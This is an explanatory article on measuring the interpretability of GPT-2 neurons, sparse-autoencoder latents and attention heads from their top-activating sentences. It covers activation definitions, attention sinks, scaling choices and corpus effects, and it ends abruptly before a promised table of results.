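# Comparing the interpretability of neurons, sparse-autoencoder latents and attention heads by their top-activating sentences

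## Neurons, latents and attention heads, and the test they are put through

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by explaining what its parts do. For a language model, it isn't obvious which parts to start from. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) treats this choice as the first step and argues that the most natural candidate, the single neuron, is a poor one. Other candidates are attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another, and latents, the hidden units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network trained on the model's internal signals. A common way to compare these units is to collect the sentences that activate each one most strongly, its top-activating examples, and have one judge score every unit by the same rule.

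### What happens to a sentence inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, smaller pieces of words. It is trained to predict the next token from the ones before it. At every position in the text, the model holds a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research studies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector, as it changes from layer to layer, the residual stream. The paper compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself; each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in.

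A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that heads are the only modules in a transformer that move information across token positions. Their example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". At the last token, a few heads in the late layers put most of their attention on "Mary" and add a vector that raises the model's score for that name. Over many such sentences, these heads' attention to the correct name averages 0.59, where each head's attention over all positions sums to 1.

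The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, works on one position at a time. It expands the 768 numbers into a hidden layer of 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to 768.

### The three units

A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer, read after the nonlinear function. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, neuron $u$ has the activation

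$$n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at the current token, $w^{\text{in}}_u$ is a fixed list of learned weights and $g$ is the nonlinear function. The block's output is the sum of $n_u w^{\text{out}}_u$ over all neurons, so each neuron adds one fixed direction to the stream, scaled by its activation.

We read a neuron's value after $g$ because $g$ acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the individual coordinates a special standing. In the residual stream, one could rotate the axes, and every matrix that touches them to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so no single coordinate is special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis whose coordinates do have this standing a privileged basis. In their view, it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable where such a basis exists. Even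 there, neurons may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

A latent is one output of an SAE's encoder. Bricken and colleagues define the activation of latent $i$ as

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i .$$

Here $x$ is the vector the researchers chose to decompose, which can be the feed-forward hidden layer, the residual stream or the output of an attention layer. $W_e$ is a learned matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder reconstructs the vector as $x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction for latent $i$. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations, and the penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given token.

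*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a latent as a single neuron in the autoencoder's hidden layer. That is the right picture, so long as one remembers that the autoencoder is a separate network and the language model runs perfectly well without it. (Many papers call latents "features", a word they also use for the properties of text that latents are supposed to capture.)

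An attention head is a bigger object. At token $t$ its output is

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, x_s W_V W_O .$$

To update the residual stream at position $t$, the head multiplies the stream at each position $s \le t$ by a value matrix $W_V$. It averages the results using the attention weights $a_{ts}$, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream at $t$. Two further matrices produce the attention weights by comparing the current token with each position. Elhage and colleagues (2021) describe where a head takes information from as completely separable from what information it moves.

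For each token, a neuron or a latent produces one number, while an attention head produces a row of attention weights and a vector of 768 numbers. Neither the weights nor the vector measures how strongly the head responds.

### How many there are, and how large

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025). The number of latents depends on the SAE. Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small SAEs* describes 12 autoencoders, one for the residual stream at each layer, with 32 latents per dimension of the stream. Each autoencoder therefore has 24,576 latents. Neuronpedia, a site for browsing model internals, lists the same number for the first autoencoder on its page *0-RES-JB*. The parameter counts in the table leave out offsets and use a head width of 64, taken from the configuration in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*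 (2026).

| Unit | Number in or for GPT-2 small | Learned parameters per unit | Output at one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 12 × 12 = 144 | 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 | attention weights and a vector of 768 numbers |
| Neuron | 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 | 2 × 768 = 1,536 | one number |
| Latent (residual-stream SAE) | 12 × 24,576 = 294,912 | 2 × 768 = 1,536 | one number |

There are 256 neurons and 2,048 latents for every head, and a head has 128 times as many parameters as either, so there is less reason to expect a head to have one simple job. The architecture fixes the numbers of heads and neurons, but the person training the SAE chooses the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons of a one-layer model. A dictionary's nominal size can overstate how many latents there are to interpret, because a latent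 that never activates has no top-activating examples. In that work, some latents stopped activating altogether during training, and the researchers had to reset them.

### Why researchers went looking for latents

Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to several unrelated patterns is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single pattern is called monosemantic.

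In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small by hand and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic too. But they judged each head by the ten latents most closely tied to it in an SAE for that layer, so any faults in the SAE carry over to the estimate.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states as $m \gg d$. This means that a model encodes many more features ($m$) than its internal vectors have dimensions ($d$). A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean". A model could fit this many features by giving them directions that are *almost* perpendicular. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially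 with $d$.

Elhage, Hume and their co-authors showed this effect in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Packing in extra features causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. But rare features seldom occur together, and the nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise, so the benefit of storing more features outweighs the interference.

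If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, the features can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons will be polysemantic. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it very unclear what to generalise from its toy networks to real ones.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemanticity either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats superposition as something a different architecture could prevent. Bricken and colleagues tried roughly that by training models in which as few as one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

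Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and text with four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better. They therefore left the language model as it was and decomposed its activations afterwards with an SAE, which minimises squared error and so avoids this particular incentive. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) recounts that polysemanticity and the toy results together set off the wider effort to decompose models this way.

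Researchers hoped that latents would be monosemantic where neurons are not, and some latents are. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports one that activates mostly on apostrophes, and almost only on them when its activation is high. But the researchers searched for that example, so it proves only that such latents exist. Testing whether the *typical* latent is easier to understand than the typical neuron or head requires scoring every unit in a sample and comparing the averages.

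### The test in four steps

The procedure is the same for each kind of unit: define an activation, collect sentences, score them, and then compare the averages across kinds. For example, imagine a neuron in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small.

The researchers first record the unit's highest value in each sentence. On "The last ferry left before dawn", the imaginary neuron stays close to zero except at "ferry", where it reaches 3.1, so they record 3.1. They do the same for a latent, using $f_i$ in place of $n_u$. For a head, they must first define a number to measure, such as the length of its output vector.

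Next, researchers run the model over, say, 100,000 sentences and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly. If 12 of these are about ferries and 8 report court verdicts, the neuron is plainly polysemantic.

The third step turns those sentences into an interpretability score. In one popular method, which *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises, a language model explains what the sentences share, and a model then uses the explanation to predict whether the unit activates on other text. The score is the accuracy of the predictions. Another method skips the explanation and shows a scorer four of the unit's sentences plus one intruder from elsewhere. The scorer has to pick the intruder, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

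In the intruder test, the scorer might see one sentence about football and four from a neuron whose top-activating sentences are split evenly between ferries and verdicts. If the four are all on one topic, or two are on each, the intruder is easy to find because football is the only topic that appears once. But about half of all possible draws contain three sentences on one topic and one on the other. Two sentences then look out of place, and the scorer has to guess between them. A scorer that errs only in these cases picks correctly about 75% of the time, so the neuron scores 0.75.

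Here, "interpretable" means "scores well on a stated test", and researchers choose both the test and the pass mark. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of SAEs for a protein model, counts a latent as interpretable if scorers find the intruder at least half the time. The ferry-and-verdict neuron, with a score of 0.75, passes by that standard even though its two topics are unrelated. The study's code also stores a weaker label for latents that beat chance by a statistically significant margin, and 61 of its 141 latents have this label.

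The last step averages the neuron's 0.75 with the scores of, say, 200 other neurons picked at random. It then compares this average with the average for 200 random latents and the average for the heads, of which there are only 144. The result is the difference between the averages.

Existing practice fits this scheme much better for neurons and latents than for heads. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), shows the same process for neurons and latents, in which researchers gather the top-activating examples and have a language model describe them. Its illustration for heads is less direct. Researchers find a neuron that helps predict a particular next token, look for prompts that activate that neuron strongly, and then trace which heads were responsible. Neuronpedia, which hosts the SAE page above, also treats heads separately. Its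 *GPT2-Small* page lists neurons next to several families of latents, but heads have their own viewer, which ranks them by properties of their attention patterns, such as how much they attend to the previous token.

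## Giving each unit one number per sentence

In the ferry example, the imaginary neuron's number for "The last ferry left before dawn" was its maximum over the sentence, 3.1. Ranking by the average instead might have put another sentence at the top of the list. For an attention head, researchers must also choose what to measure. The judge sees only the sentences that these choices rank highest, so a poor choice can make a unit with a clear pattern seem to have none, or the reverse.

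### From tokens to a sentence

Suppose a unit has activation $n_t$ at token $t$ of a sentence with $T$ tokens. The two obvious summaries are the maximum and the average:

$$\max_t n_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_t n_t .$$

The maximum activation across a sentence's tokens is the usual choice for collecting top-activating examples. It suits a unit that responds to one word or punctuation mark, because one strong activation is enough to give the sentence a high score. The average suits a unit that responds to a property of the whole passage, such as its language, and activates moderately on many tokens.

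Longer sentences tend to have higher maximum activations, because adding tokens can raise the maximum but can't lower it. If a unit has a 0.1% chance of exceeding a given activation level at each token, and the tokens are independent, it exceeds that level in about 1% of 10-token sentences and 9.5% of 100-token sentences.

The average has the opposite bias, because it dilutes isolated responses. Suppose the ferry neuron's activation is −0.1 on every word except "ferry". Its average over the six tokens of the sentence above is 0.43, but its average over a 60-token sentence that mentions a ferry once is about −0.05. A 60-token sentence about tax law, with an activation of −0.02 on every token, would rank above that long ferry sentence. Replacing negative values with zero before averaging prevents this, but the long ferry sentence's average is still only a tenth of the short one's.

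Length matters even more for a head if its number comes from a pair of tokens, one attending and one attended to. A 10-token sentence has 55 such pairs (counting each token paired with itself) and a 100-token sentence has 5,050, so the longer sentence has about 92 times as many chances to produce a large maximum. Cutting the corpus into excerpts of equal length removes most of this problem for every kind of unit.

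### Neurons

GPT-2 passes each neuron's input through a function called GELU, which returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, and a value between about −0.17 and zero when the input is negative. Only positive activations can be large, so a list of the highest activations covers nearly all the times a GPT-2 neuron adds much to the residual stream.

That stops being true in many newer models, whose feed-forward blocks use gated units. McCormick (2025) illustrates the arrangement with Llama 3 8B, a Meta model whose vectors have 4,096 entries and whose feed-forward hidden layer has 14,336. The block multiplies the current token by a set of input weights and also by a set of gate weights, and combines the two results into one activation per neuron. In the common version, SwiGLU, the formula is

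$$n_u = \text{swish}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}}_u)\,(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u), \qquad \text{swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The second factor can have either sign. If the gate's input is 4 and the second factor is −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the formula has no lower bound. A gated neuron can therefore have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, and different things may produce each.

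The sign of a neuron's activation is also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both $w^{\text{in}}_u$ and $w^{\text{out}}_u$ reverses the sign of every activation $n_u$ but leaves $n_u w^{\text{out}}_u$ unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. Two models that behave identically could therefore have completely different top-activating sentences for the same neuron.

Ranking by $|n_u|$ avoids an arbitrary choice of sign, but it mixes sentences from the positive and negative ends, so a neuron that is easy to interpret at each end may look polysemantic. Researchers can instead make a list for each end and score the two lists separately. This is fairer as long as both scores count. Keeping only the better score would give every neuron a second chance to score well, which a latent doesn't get because its activation is never negative.

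Neurons are the units of the feed-forward block's hidden layer. The block's output is also a vector, with 768 entries in GPT-2 small, and these are just as easy to record and rank. But each entry is a sum over all the neurons, and the axes of the output space are no more special than the residual stream's. A study that scored these entries and reported them as "neurons" would give latents an easier comparison than the hidden layer does.

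### Latents

For a latent, the natural choice is the encoder's output, $f_i(x)$. It is zero or positive, so only the top end of its range needs examining. The reconstruction doesn't determine its scale, because multiplying the latent's encoder weights and offset by 10 and dividing its decoder direction $d_i$ by 10 makes every activation ten times as large but leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

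This freedom also affects training. With a plain penalty on $f_i$, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate, without making the activations any sparser. Researchers prevent this either by holding every $d_i$ at length 1 or by penalising the product $f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, where $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is the length (norm) of $d_i$.

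The product $f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ is the length of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, and rescaling doesn't change it. Since $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is the same on every token, $f_i$ and $f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ rank one latent's sentences identically. They can give very different comparisons between latents, whether from the same autoencoder or different ones.

Some autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest latents at each token and set the rest to zero. In these, a latent can drop to zero because other latents rose, even though it matches the input as well as before. Recording the value before the cut avoids this, but the decoder uses the value after the cut.

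### Attention heads

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a browser for attention heads at Anthropic. In *HeadVis*, they explain that heads are harder to display than neurons because their outputs are not confined to one direction, they combine two separate computations, and they act across the whole context. Any single number for a head has to reflect mainly where it attends, mainly what it outputs, or a blend of the two.

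It helps to name the vector that the head would write if it put all its attention on one token $s$: call it $u_s = x_s W_V W_O$. The head's output at token $t$ is then $h_t = \sum_s a_{ts} u_s$. The attention weights $a_{ts}$ come from query-key scores $z_{ts}$:

$$z_{ts} = \frac{(x_t W_Q)\cdot(x_s W_K)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{z_{tr}}} .$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the learned matrices that produce queries and keys, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of the head, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. Several quantities in these formulas could serve as a head's activation.

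| Candidate | Formula | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Largest attention weight | $\max_s a_{ts}$ | everything about what the head writes |
| Norm of the write from one token | $a_{ts}\lVert u_s \rVert$ | the direction of the write, and any cancellation with other writes |
| Norm of the whole output | $\lVert h_t \rVert$ | the direction, and which token the information came from |
| Projection on a chosen direction $r$ | $h_t \cdot r$ | whatever the head writes at right angles to $r$ |
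| Query-key score | $z_{ts}$ | competition from other tokens, and what the head writes |

The largest attention weight is the easiest number to read off and display, and it always lies between 0 and 1. However, a head can attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it.

The two norms both measure what the head writes, but they can rank the same sentence differently. Suppose a head puts 0.40 of its attention on a token with $\lVert u_s \rVert = 3.0$ and 0.60 on another with $\lVert u_s \rVert = 2.0$. Each weighted vector has length 1.2. If the two vectors point in opposite directions, they cancel and $\lVert h_t \rVert$ is zero. The sentence would then rank high by the pairwise norm, although the head changed nothing at token $t$. However, a judge can't use the norm of the whole output to find which earlier word to look at.

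Projection is the most specific of the candidates. For the heads in GPT-2 small that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence about the store, $r$ could be the direction that raises the model's score for "Mary". The result is a signed number, much like a neuron's activation, and a large positive value means that the head's output strongly raises that score. But the researcher has to choose $r$, which requires guessing in advance what the head does. A head that copies many different names would look like a "Mary" head if $r$ were the direction for "Mary".

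The query-key score describes the match between two particular tokens, which makes it attractive for studies of which pairs of signals a head matches. But it isn't comparable from one attending token to the next. A score of 12 gives an attention weight of just 0.12 if the only competitor scores 14, while a score of 3 gives a weight of 0.95 if the only competitor scores 0. Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the weights, so a list of the highest raw scores may be full of pairs in which the head barely attended to the token.

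There is no settled definition of this number, even within a single tool. Luger and colleagues group a head's examples by its maximum attention weight, but use the norm of the output to choose token pairs for a plot of the head's internal vectors.

### Why the first token has to go

The first token in a text can attend only to itself, and its attention weights must sum to 1, so its weight on itself is exactly 1 in every sentence and for every head. If researchers scored each sentence by the largest weight over all token pairs, every sentence would tie at 1, and the "top-activating" sentences would be the first ones in the file.

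Leaving out the first token as an *attending* token is not enough, because later tokens also attend to it heavily. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even where it has nothing useful to move, and many heads then put the weight on the first token, which is visible from every later position. Researchers call this an attention sink. A head can put nearly all its weight there while writing almost nothing. *Attention heads*, a teaching page from Understanding Data, draws 2 of its 12 example heads as attention sinks. Its patterns are illustrations, not measurements, so the proportion doesn't show how common sinks are, but the page treats the sink as one of the standard patterns.

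Anthropic's *headvis*, the public code for the browser, deals with both problems by skipping row 0 and column 0 of the attention matrix whenever it takes a maximum. This excludes the first token both as the attending token and as the token attended to. Anyone preparing the data has to compute the head's maximum activation the same way.

How much information this exclusion loses depends on the text. If researchers begin every text with the same special marker, the model's vector at that position is always the same, because no earlier token can influence it. A head then copies the same vector from that position every time, scaled by the attention weight, so excluding it loses little. But if the text begins with "Mary", the exclusion also removes a name that the head might be copying. The simple solution is to add a marker to the front of the text before running the model, provided the model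 still works well with one.

After the exclusion, the remaining weights should stay as they are. If a head gives 0.98 to the first token and 0.02 to everything else, rescaling the 0.02 to sum to 1 would make an inactive head look active.

Excluding the first token leaves two distortions. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each of the first two tokens a weight of 0.50 when it is at the second token, but gives each of the first hundred tokens only 0.01 when it is at the hundredth. Its largest weights therefore come near the start of every text, regardless of content, so researchers may want to skip several early positions instead of just one. Heads can also attend heavily to commas, full stops and other separators, which a rule about the first token does not exclude.

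### Three sentences, two rankings

A hypothetical attention head copies names, and its corpus includes three sentences. In sentence A, "The committee met again, then adjourned", the head attends mostly to the comma. In sentence B, "Yesterday Anna said that Anna would drive", it attends from the second "Anna" to the first. In sentence C, "It rained all week", it attends to the first token.

| Sentence | Attended token | Attention weight | $\lVert u_s \rVert$ | Norm of the write |
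|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the comma | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| B | the first "Anna" | 0.40 | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| C | "It" (first token) | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |

Attention weight gives the order C, A, B, and the norm of the write gives the reverse, B, A, C. A judge given the top sentences by weight would see first tokens and commas, and might report that the head responds to position and punctuation, whereas a judge given the top sentences by norm would see repeated names.

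Excluding the first token helps only with C, whose remaining weight is at most 0.02. Even if all of that weight went to a token with a norm of 3.0, the write would have a length of 0.06. But A still ranks above B by attention weight, 0.95 to 0.40, even though B's write is more than six times as long. Researchers who use attention weights therefore need to exclude the first token, but doing so isn't enough.

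The norm measures only the size of a head's write. If B had a write of length 1.20 that carried a date instead of a name, the number in the last column would be the same. The norm picks out sentences in which the head wrote a lot, and the judge has to work out whether the head wrote the same kind of thing each time.

### How the Transformer Debugger does it

OpenAI's Superalignment team made the Transformer Debugger, a tool that displays neurons, heads and latents side by side. It is meant to help people investigate specific behaviours of small language models, such as why a model chose one next token over another. InfoQ (2024) reported when the tool was released that it came with collections of top-activating examples for all three kinds of unit. According to its README, which Ecosyste.ms' *openai/transformer-debugger* reproduces, the debugger finds the units that contribute to a behaviour,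 shows automatically generated explanations of what activates them most strongly, and traces connections between them. Its latents come from autoencoders for both the feed-forward and the attention blocks.

For heads, the debugger's code computes a number for each pair of tokens by multiplying the attention weight by the length of the vector the head would write from the attended token ($a_{ts}\lVert u_s \rVert$ in the notation above). It then flattens the triangle of possible pairs into one list, so that a head's numbers fit the record format it uses for neurons. For a 100-token text, a neuron's record holds 100 numbers, and a head's holds 5,050.

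The same code can also compute the attention weight alone, the norm of the whole output at each token, and projections. One projection uses a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the residual stream would most increase a chosen output of the model. Another measures how much the head contributes to a particular latent. The README doesn't specify which quantity was used to rank the published examples for heads. The pairwise norm is the most likely, because the description at the top of the code gives it as the first example of a head's number.

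OpenAI also wrote a version of its automatic explainer for attention heads. A neuron's explanation describes what the neuron responds to in a text, whereas a head's explanation takes the form "attends to" one kind of token "from" another. Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head* page lists 20 recent explanations that users generated with this explainer, such as one about attending to "iPhone" from "Android".

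All 20 of those explanations are for latents, though, not attention heads. Seventeen are for latents from a residual-stream autoencoder, which have a single number at each token and no second token to attend from. The explainer still wrote a "to" and a "from" because of the prompt, so that wording is not evidence that the unit moves information between tokens.

Ten of the 20 explanations also mention the beginning of the sequence, and several describe it attending to itself. The list isn't enough to tell whether the latents are really active there or whether the step that turned single activations into pairs produced the pattern. For a real head, "attends from the first token to itself" would be true of every text, so it would explain nothing. Dropping the first token from the examples before the explainer receives them would prevent that kind of answer.

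### Where scale comes back

Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by seven doesn't change the order of its sentences, whether researchers rank them by maximum or by average activation, so the top 20 stay the same. Taking the square root of every positive activation also preserves the order under the maximum, but it can change the order under the average because it shrinks large activations proportionally more than medium ones. If the judge sees only the sentences, without their activation values, it doesn't matter that one unit's activations reach 3 and another's reach 300.

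Many procedures attach numbers, however. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain neurons, and in this type of explanation the explainer typically receives the tokens with their activations. Raw values can reveal what kind of unit produced them. For example, a list with values above 1 can't consist of attention weights, and a list with small negative values can't come from a latent. In one blind comparison of neurons with latents, a rater could recognise the raw neurons from their magnitudes alone.

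A common remedy is to divide each unit's activations by its largest one and convert them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. This hides the original scale, but it makes everything depend on a single extreme value. Imagine a neuron that reaches 2 at every mention of a ferry. If its largest activation anywhere is 2.5, each mention gets an 8. If it also reaches 50 on one odd string of punctuation, each mention is at 4% of the maximum, which is 0.4 on the new scale and rounds to 0. The explainer would see a neuron that ignores ferries. (Rounding down is harsher still, since it removes everything below 10% of the maximum.)

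Rounding affects some kinds of unit more than others. A latent is exactly zero at most tokens, and rounding leaves those zeros unchanged. A neuron that peaks at 3.1 and has an activation of 0.2 on unrelated words gets a 1 on each of those words, which the explainer may try to account for. Enlarging the corpus can also change the rounded values, because a larger corpus is more likely to contain a new extreme value, which makes the same activation round to a smaller number.

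Dividing by a high percentile is less sensitive to one outlier. But a latent that is active on one token in 2,000 has a 99.9th percentile of zero, so the division is undefined. Researchers can take the percentile among only the non-zero activations, though this treats latents differently from neurons, which are almost never exactly zero.

Ranks avoid the issue of size. Anthropic sorts each head's examples into ten bands by activation, from the lowest tenth to the highest, so a user can browse comparable bands for any head. But for a latent that is active in 1% of sentences, the nine lower bands and nine-tenths of the highest band contain only zeros. Hiding the numbers and marking only the strongest tokens is simpler, but it still requires a rule for which tokens to mark, such as "above half the unit's maximum", and the outlier at 50 would spoil that rule too.

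Scale also matters when researchers compare activations across units, for instance by counting how often each unit exceeds the same threshold. A head measured by attention weight would never exceed a threshold of 1.5, because attention weights are at most 1. The natural common measure is the length of the vector that each unit writes: $|n_u|\,\lVert w^{\text{out}}_u \rVert$ for a neuron, $f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ for a latent and $\lVert h_t \rVert$ for a head. If the autoencoder was trained on the feed-forward hidden layer, the latent's vector is in that layer's space and must first be converted to the residual stream's. A latent writes to a reconstruction, so its number describes what it would contribute if the reconstruction replaced the original vector.

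Equal lengths don't guarantee equal influence either, because later blocks don't read the residual stream directly. They first apply a layer norm, which divides the vector at each token by a measure of its spread, $\sigma$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, $\gamma$. *The AI safety puzzle everyone avoids*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes applying the same scaling to a head's or neuron's contribution:

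$$\text{landed}_i = \frac{\text{write}_i}{\sigma}\cdot \gamma_i .$$

Rescaling by the layer norm can reorder a unit's sentences, unlike multiplying every write by the same positive number, because $\sigma$ differs from token to token. Ignoring $\gamma$, a write of length 2.0 where $\sigma$ is 4 becomes 0.5, and a write of length 1.0 where $\sigma$ is 1 stays 1.0, so the shorter write now ranks first. The rescaled length is more useful for questions about what later blocks receive, but each block has its own layer norm with its own $\gamma$, and the researcher has to choose which one to use. Rescaling also does little to make different kinds of unit in the same place comparable, since writes that pass through the same layer norm at the same token are divided by the same $\sigma$.

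One difference between heads and the other units remains after any rescaling. A neuron or a latent always writes along a single line, whereas a head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions. If a head writes vectors of length 1.2 at right angles to each other in two sentences, both sentences get the same number, although later blocks may respond to the vectors in entirely different ways. Fixing a direction for each head would make its number behave like a neuron's, but the test would then be of one direction rather than the whole head. Testing 64 directions for every head in GPT-2 small would mean scoring 9,216 directions.

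## Choosing the sentences: corpus, sampling and how often a unit fires

With one number per sentence, researchers can rank a corpus for any unit. The sentences the judge sees depend on the corpus and on which part of the ranking researchers sample. These choices affect some units more than others, because a neuron can be active a thousand times as often as a latent.

### The corpus

A unit can seem to mean different things in different corpora. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) warned of this early, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, a Google language model, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia text and online novels. They read the ten sentences from each source that activated a unit most strongly. For unit 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the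 top question-answering passages began with a date and described historical events, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

These units were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not neurons of a feed-forward hidden layer. Their top sentences were no more likely to show a pattern than those of random directions in the same space. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of 25 coordinates and 82% of 33 random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of ten sentences. On average, a coordinate showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

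Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each source occupies its own region of the space. Within each region, the sentences furthest along any given direction are often neighbours, so they resemble one another whether or not the direction stands for anything. The annotators also contributed, with one reporting 1.6 patterns per list and another only 0.56. Some patterns were real, though. For 1.9% of the pairs of a coordinate and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the coordinate in all four sources, which would almost never happen by chance.

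They advise repeating the test on several datasets. This matters especially for neurons, because a neuron has a top 20 in any corpus, even one with no sentences on the subject it responds to. A latent may stay at zero in such a corpus. That should make latents less prone to the illusion, but it leaves some of them with no examples to score.

### Latents that go missing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, counted how many latents this affects. They ran Google's Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens from the public corpus RedPajama-v2, in batches of 256 tokens, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents per layer. On average, 15% of a layer's latents (about 20,000) never activated, and 30% (about 39,000) activated no more than 200 times.

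Much of this came from the set-up. When the model read 1,024 tokens at a time, as it had when the SAEs were trained, only 5% of latents never fired. With 256-token batches from the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, 1% never fired and 15% fired fewer than 200 times. Dictionary size matters too. In a smaller SAE for the same model, with 16,000 latents, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama.

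The problem persists in newer models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. A third of the 262,000 latents in one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B never fired on their sample of web text, compared with about 1% in one for Qwen 3 14B.

A study that samples "200 random latents" from those with enough activating examples draws from a filtered population, while its neurons come from the full one. Suppose 30% of latents are excluded, the rest average 0.76 on some test, and guessing scores 0.51. The average for the whole dictionary is about 0.69 if the excluded latents would score no better than guessing, and 0.76 if they would score like the rest. Paulo and colleagues found that active latents were about as interpretable on RedPajama as on the Pile, but that doesn't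 show how the rarest ones would score. A fair report would give the number of excluded latents next to the average.

### Length and number of excerpts

How much text the model reads and how much of it the judge sees both matter. Paulo and colleagues let the model read 256 tokens but showed the explainer model 32-token excerpts. Excerpt length made little difference. On a detection test, in which a judge uses the explanation to decide whether an excerpt activates the latent, median accuracy was 0.74 for excerpts of 16 or 32 tokens and 0.70 for excerpts of 64.

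Short excerpts can hide a pattern that depends on distant text, and the researchers expected their procedure to miss such latents. The problem is worse for attention heads. If a head attends from one token to a name 100 tokens back, no 32-token excerpt can contain both. The researchers can instead show two windows, one around each token, but the judge's reading task is then harder than for a neuron.

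The number of examples matters slightly more. Median detection accuracy rose from 0.71 with 10 examples to 0.74 with 40, then fell to 0.73 with 60. These differences are small compared with the spread between latents: with 40 examples, the middle half of latents scored between 0.63 and 0.85. All of these figures are for latents, and a neuron with several unrelated meanings could gain more from extra examples, because 10 examples might contain only one or two of its meanings.

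### Top examples or the whole range

Most researchers' first choice is to show a unit's highest activations, but these may not represent what the unit usually does. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 latents of the Gemma SAE. They gave the explainer examples chosen in three ways, then scored every explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples per latent. For scoring, they always took ten activating examples from each decile (a tenth of the latent's non-zero activations, sorted by strength).

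The table shows the median scores. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The embedding score measures how well the explanation retrieves activating excerpts by similarity of meaning. Randomly assigned explanations scored 0.51 on all three.

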